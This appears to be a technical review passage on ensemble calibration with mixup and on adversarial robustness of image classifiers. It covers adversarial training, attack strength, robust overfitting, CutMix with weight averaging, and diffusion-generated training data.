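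Wen and colleagues' results on corrupted images also suggest that separate weights help. BatchEnsemble is not dropout, but its members also share most of their weights. It had an ECE of 12.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 19.1% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 9.8% and 13.8% for the deep ensemble, at about the same accuracy. Even the deep ensemble's confidence was far from reliable under corruption, with its ECE rising from 0.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 9.8% on CIFAR-10-C.

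### Why mixup makes ensembles underconfident

Averaging usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence. That corrects overconfident networks, but networks trained with strong mixup may already be underconfident. These figures are invented:

| Members trained with | Accuracy of each member | Confidence of each member | Ensemble accuracy | Ensemble confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 80% | 88% | 83% | 84% |
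| mixup | 81% | 76% | 84% | 71% |

The ordinary ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated, while the mixup ensemble's underconfidence grows from 5 points to 13. Wen and colleagues found this pattern with Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and deep ensembles. Strong label smoothing had a similar effect. They argue that soft labels make a network's predictions less confident even on clear images, and that differences between the ensemble's predictions then lower its confidence further.

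Their remedy, CAMixup, turns mixup on and off for each class. After every pass through the training data, it compares each class's accuracy with the network's average confidence on validation images. In the next pass, it applies mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

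With BatchEnsemble this worked well. Mixup had raised the ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 2.8% to 9.7%, and CAMixup brought it down to 2.3% while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. On ImageNet there was less to repair, with an ECE of 2.1% for mixup and 1.5% for CAMixup. The remedy was less complete for deep ensembles:

| Members trained with | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
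|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| CAMixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Mixup improved calibration on corrupted images because the ordinary ensemble was overconfident there. AugMix, which doesn't mix labels, was more accurate than mixup or CAMixup on both datasets. It also had the best calibration in three of the four columns, but its ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was more than double the ordinary ensemble's, so leaving labels unmixed doesn't guarantee good calibration.

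Wen and colleagues used the strong setting $\alpha = 1$, so weaker mixup is also worth trying. Rahaman and Thiery, who found the same problem independently, proposed temperature scaling, which is best applied after averaging. Wu and Gales showed in 2021 that calibrated members do not always make a calibrated ensemble, and the average of four calibrated networks is often underconfident. A temperature below 1, fitted to the averaged prediction, can correct this on clean images. When Wen and colleagues added temperature scaling to CAMixup, calibration improved further on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

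Ensemble members can also differ in their training images. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each member with a different augmentation and includes some unaltered images to protect calibration on ordinary inputs. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration on ordinary and shifted images.

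## Adversarial attacks: the methods alone and with adversarial training

A linear model shows how much more damage a deliberate change can do than a random one of the same size. Suppose the model's score for the correct class is $w \cdot x$, and each pixel value may change by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker who moves every value in the direction that lowers the score can reduce it by

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

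If each value instead moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the change in the score averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If all the weights are the same size, the attack changes the score 55 times as much as a typical random change, so training on random changes prepares a classifier poorly for an attack.

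### Training on the worst change

Adversarial training makes the attack part of training. It looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the most damaging allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon}\; \ell\big(f(x_k + \delta;\, \theta),\, y_k\big)$$

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so PGD approximates it:

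1. Take a batch of images and add a small random change to each.
2. Run several PGD steps to find a change within the size limit that raises the loss.
3. Update the weights on the altered images, with their original labels.
4. Search again for the next batch, because the updated network has different weaknesses.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each PGD step needs its own gradient, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual.

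Researchers compare other claims of adversarial robustness with adversarial training because attempts to break it have failed. Rice and colleagues list several defences that stronger attacks defeated, including detectors of altered images and preprocessing methods that only obscured the gradients. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at test time, which would include Monte Carlo dropout, because attacks designed for such defences often succeed.

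Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. Where the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture was known, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A method that needed little compute and gave similar protection without this loss would be very useful, but it would have to withstand equally strong attacks.

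### What stronger attacks did to mixup's gains

The early claims that mixup improves adversarial robustness relied on FGSM, an attack that takes only one step. Zhang and colleagues reported that mixup made a network 2.7 times as robust to FGSM when the attacker could use the network's own gradients. Neither the mixup network nor the ordinary one was robust to the version of FGSM that takes several steps.

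*Manifold Mixup* (2018) gives these accuracies under FGSM:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3% | 21.5% |
| mixup | 71.5% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial training, seven PGD steps | 56.1% | 72.8% |

Mixup's 15-point lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reflects the weakness of the FGSM attack more than the robustness of mixup. The paper warns about gradient masking, and its own variant of mixup, which mixes internal activations, did not significantly improve robustness to PGD. Even an undefended network can look fairly robust under FGSM. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), an ordinary vision transformer kept 44.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, but 0.3% under 20-step PGD and none under AutoAttack.

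The theory linking mixup to adversarial robustness also has little experimental support on images. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* tested the theory's prediction with FGSM on 1,000 house-number images.

More elaborate mixing also leaves classifiers vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) combines two images based on the importance of their regions. On TinyImageNet, its FGSM error was 92.7%. Adding adversarial changes with 10% probability during training lowered that to 86.1%, with almost no change in clean error.

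Mixup can also be combined with full adversarial training, and early tests suggested that this raised clean accuracy without reducing adversarial robustness. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) repeated the test with longer attacks. A wide residual network trained with the combination had 45.0% accuracy after ten PGD steps but only 36.4% after 1,000, so it was much less robust than the short attack suggested. The accuracy of the paper's own method fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%, though its clean accuracy was 2 points lower than the combination's. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but that does not easily explain the drop between the short and long attacks on the same network.

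### Stochastic depth and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit for the whole network. A skipped block passes its input along unchanged, so its constant is 1. Nayal and colleagues hoped to limit the magnification by skipping later blocks more often, with the drop rate

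$$r_l = 1 - \kappa^{l/L}$$

for block $l$ of $L$. They trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks, on CIFAR-10 with $\kappa = 0.7$ and no adversarial training. The accuracies under attack use a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack, first PGD variant | AutoAttack, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 91.0% | 46.5% | 30.4% | 29.2% | 28.5% |
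| Linear schedule, up to 0.1 | 89.3% | 44.5% | 26.0% | 24.9% | 24.1% |
| Lipschitz-guided schedule | 90.9% | 49.2% | 33.1% | 32.1% | 31.1% |

The new schedule gained 2.6 to 2.9 points under each attack. The ordinary linear schedule lost 2 to 4.4 points, although the paper's discussion claims it improved adversarial robustness. AutoAttack is a much better test than FGSM alone, but the 28.5% accuracy of the network without skipping is suspicious. An undefended network should not normally keep that much accuracy under AutoAttack at this limit, and the undefended transformer in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* kept none, though possibly under a different limit. If the attacks were weaker than intended, a gain of under 3 points could disappear at the intended strength. The paper also doesn't report variation between training runs.

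The theory's derivation also swaps the probabilities of keeping and skipping a layer. A layer with a constant of 2 and a drop rate of 0.1 should contribute 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average, but the derivation gives 1.1. The resulting bound rises with the drop rate, whereas the method requires it to fall. When Nayal and colleagues measured the magnification directly, it averaged 0.0119 with their schedule and 0.0111 without skipping.

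The drop rates they used are also unclear. Their formula gives 2.9%, 16.3% and 30% for the first, sixth and last blocks, while their worked example gives 2.5%, 4.3% and 9.9%. The experiment does not establish that stochastic depth protects against attacks, but it is a reason to test the schedule again with published code.

### Dropout under attack

The most extensive recent test of dropout under attack uses records of network traffic instead of images. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of small neural networks that detect intrusions. The networks had one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features, and the attacks were FGSM, PGD and a similar multi-step method.

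Dropout at a rate of 0.5 barely changed the share of attacks that succeeded. The success rate was slightly lower with dropout in some cases, such as the five-layer network, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. If those intervals also include the variation between attack sizes and feature sets, as they do in the paper's other comparisons, they could be too wide to reveal a small but consistent effect. Comparing each dropout network with an otherwise identical one without dropout would test this better. The results show no sign of a large benefit. The study did not use AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients.

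The paper's main claim is that a shallow ReLU network with about 30 features resists attacks better than deeper, adversarially trained ones. The lack of a gradient-free attack matters more for this claim, because elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, and an attack that doesn't need gradients might remove that advantage. They also compared the shallow network with deep networks that used all the features, so the comparison doesn't show how much adversarial training would have helped the shallow one.

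### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network less robust to attacks if it goes on too long. Rice and colleagues found that error on attacked test images often reached a minimum soon after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting:

| Dataset | Size limit | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end |
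|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so choosing a network by clean accuracy alone would have meant keeping the less robust one.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which tests the network on attacked held-out images throughout training and keeps the version that does best. This worked as well as TRADES, a more complicated method that balances the loss on clean images against the effect of an attack. Under the same 20-step attack, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping had 42.3% error, compared with a published 43.4% for TRADES.

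Rice and colleagues then tested whether regularisation or augmentation could do better. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ten-step PGD:

| Method added to adversarial training | Error at the end | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|
| None, stopped early | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Weight decay | 55.2% or 51.4% (the paper gives both) | 46.4% |
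| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Training to the end with Cutout or mixup was about 2 points worse than stopping early. Combining either method with early stopping worked about as well as early stopping alone. Mixup's apparent advantage of 0.4 points is less than one standard error for 10,000 test images. The lowest errors are also slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues picked them on those same images.

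Only adding 500,000 extra images made a clear difference. Another network had labelled these images, so some labels were wrong. Rice and colleagues did not test dropout. They measured errors with ten-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so all the true errors may be higher.

### Why CutMix needed weight averaging

A year later, CutMix did improve adversarial training, but only together with a second method. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) kept a running average $\theta'$ of the network's weights $\theta$, updated after every training step:

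$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

They tested with the averaged weights. With $\tau = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or ten passes through CIFAR-10 at their batch size.

For a 28-layer wide residual network with a limit of 8/255, the accuracies under attack were:

| Augmentation | Ordinary weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
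| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

(The 52.5% follows from the gain they report for combining two separately trained CutMix networks.)

CutMix without averaging lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and averaging without CutMix raised it by 0.8 points. Using both raised it by 3.8 points, about 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, so researchers who tested each method only on its own would have rejected CutMix.

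Rebuffi and colleagues explain this through robust overfitting. Averaging the weights acts like an ensemble of networks from different moments in training, which works best when the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. Late in training, accuracy under attack stays level with CutMix but falls with random crops, so the random-crop average includes increasingly bad networks. Networks saved at three points in one CutMix run had about the same accuracy, yet out of 10,000 test images, each misclassified an average of 888 that both of the others got right.

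Averaging weights is not generally the same as averaging predictions. The two agree if the predictions change linearly with the weights, and Rebuffi and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks come close enough to this for the comparison to be useful.

They used a strong test that combined two PGD attacks from AutoAttack with another attack that targets the wrong classes one at a time. With averaged weights, CutMix beat random crops by 1.8 to 3.6 points in all six architectures tested on CIFAR-10, reaching 60.1% with the largest one. The gain was 2 points on TinyImageNet but only 0.5 on house-number images, perhaps because those images often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add a misleading one. CutMix also lowered the clean accuracy of an 18-layer network by 2.6 points.

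Mixup gained only 0.9 points with averaging, and worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, where most blends stay close to one of the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail that adversarial training needs, while CutMix preserves it inside each patch. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the benefit of CutMix seemed to require the smooth activation function Swish and no weight decay on the batch normalisation layers.

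### Training on generated images

Larger gains have since come from images generated by diffusion models, which turn random noise into images by removing the noise step by step. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of Rebuffi and colleagues' work, already reported gains of 2.5 and 4.1 points from such images in two comparisons.

The current approach uses millions of them. The diffusion model needs no real images beyond the original training set, so the method does not depend on collecting more data. Pin-Han Huang and colleagues list these CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255:

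| Generated images | Network | Passes | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |

The networks and training lengths differ, so the number of images does not explain the whole improvement. But training length alone seems to matter less, since with 1 million images, going from 400 to 800 passes added only 0.6 points.

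Huang and colleagues' own method trains the classifier's internal activations to resemble those of the diffusion model. This raised the transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.0%, and its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it raised a ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack from 54.3% to 56.4%. These comparisons do not include CutMix, so they do not show whether CutMix still helps when generated images already limit robust overfitting.

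The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack. Larger networks and more generated data should raise accuracy under attack, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes evidence that it will level off near 90%, partly because people misclassify some of the attacked images too.
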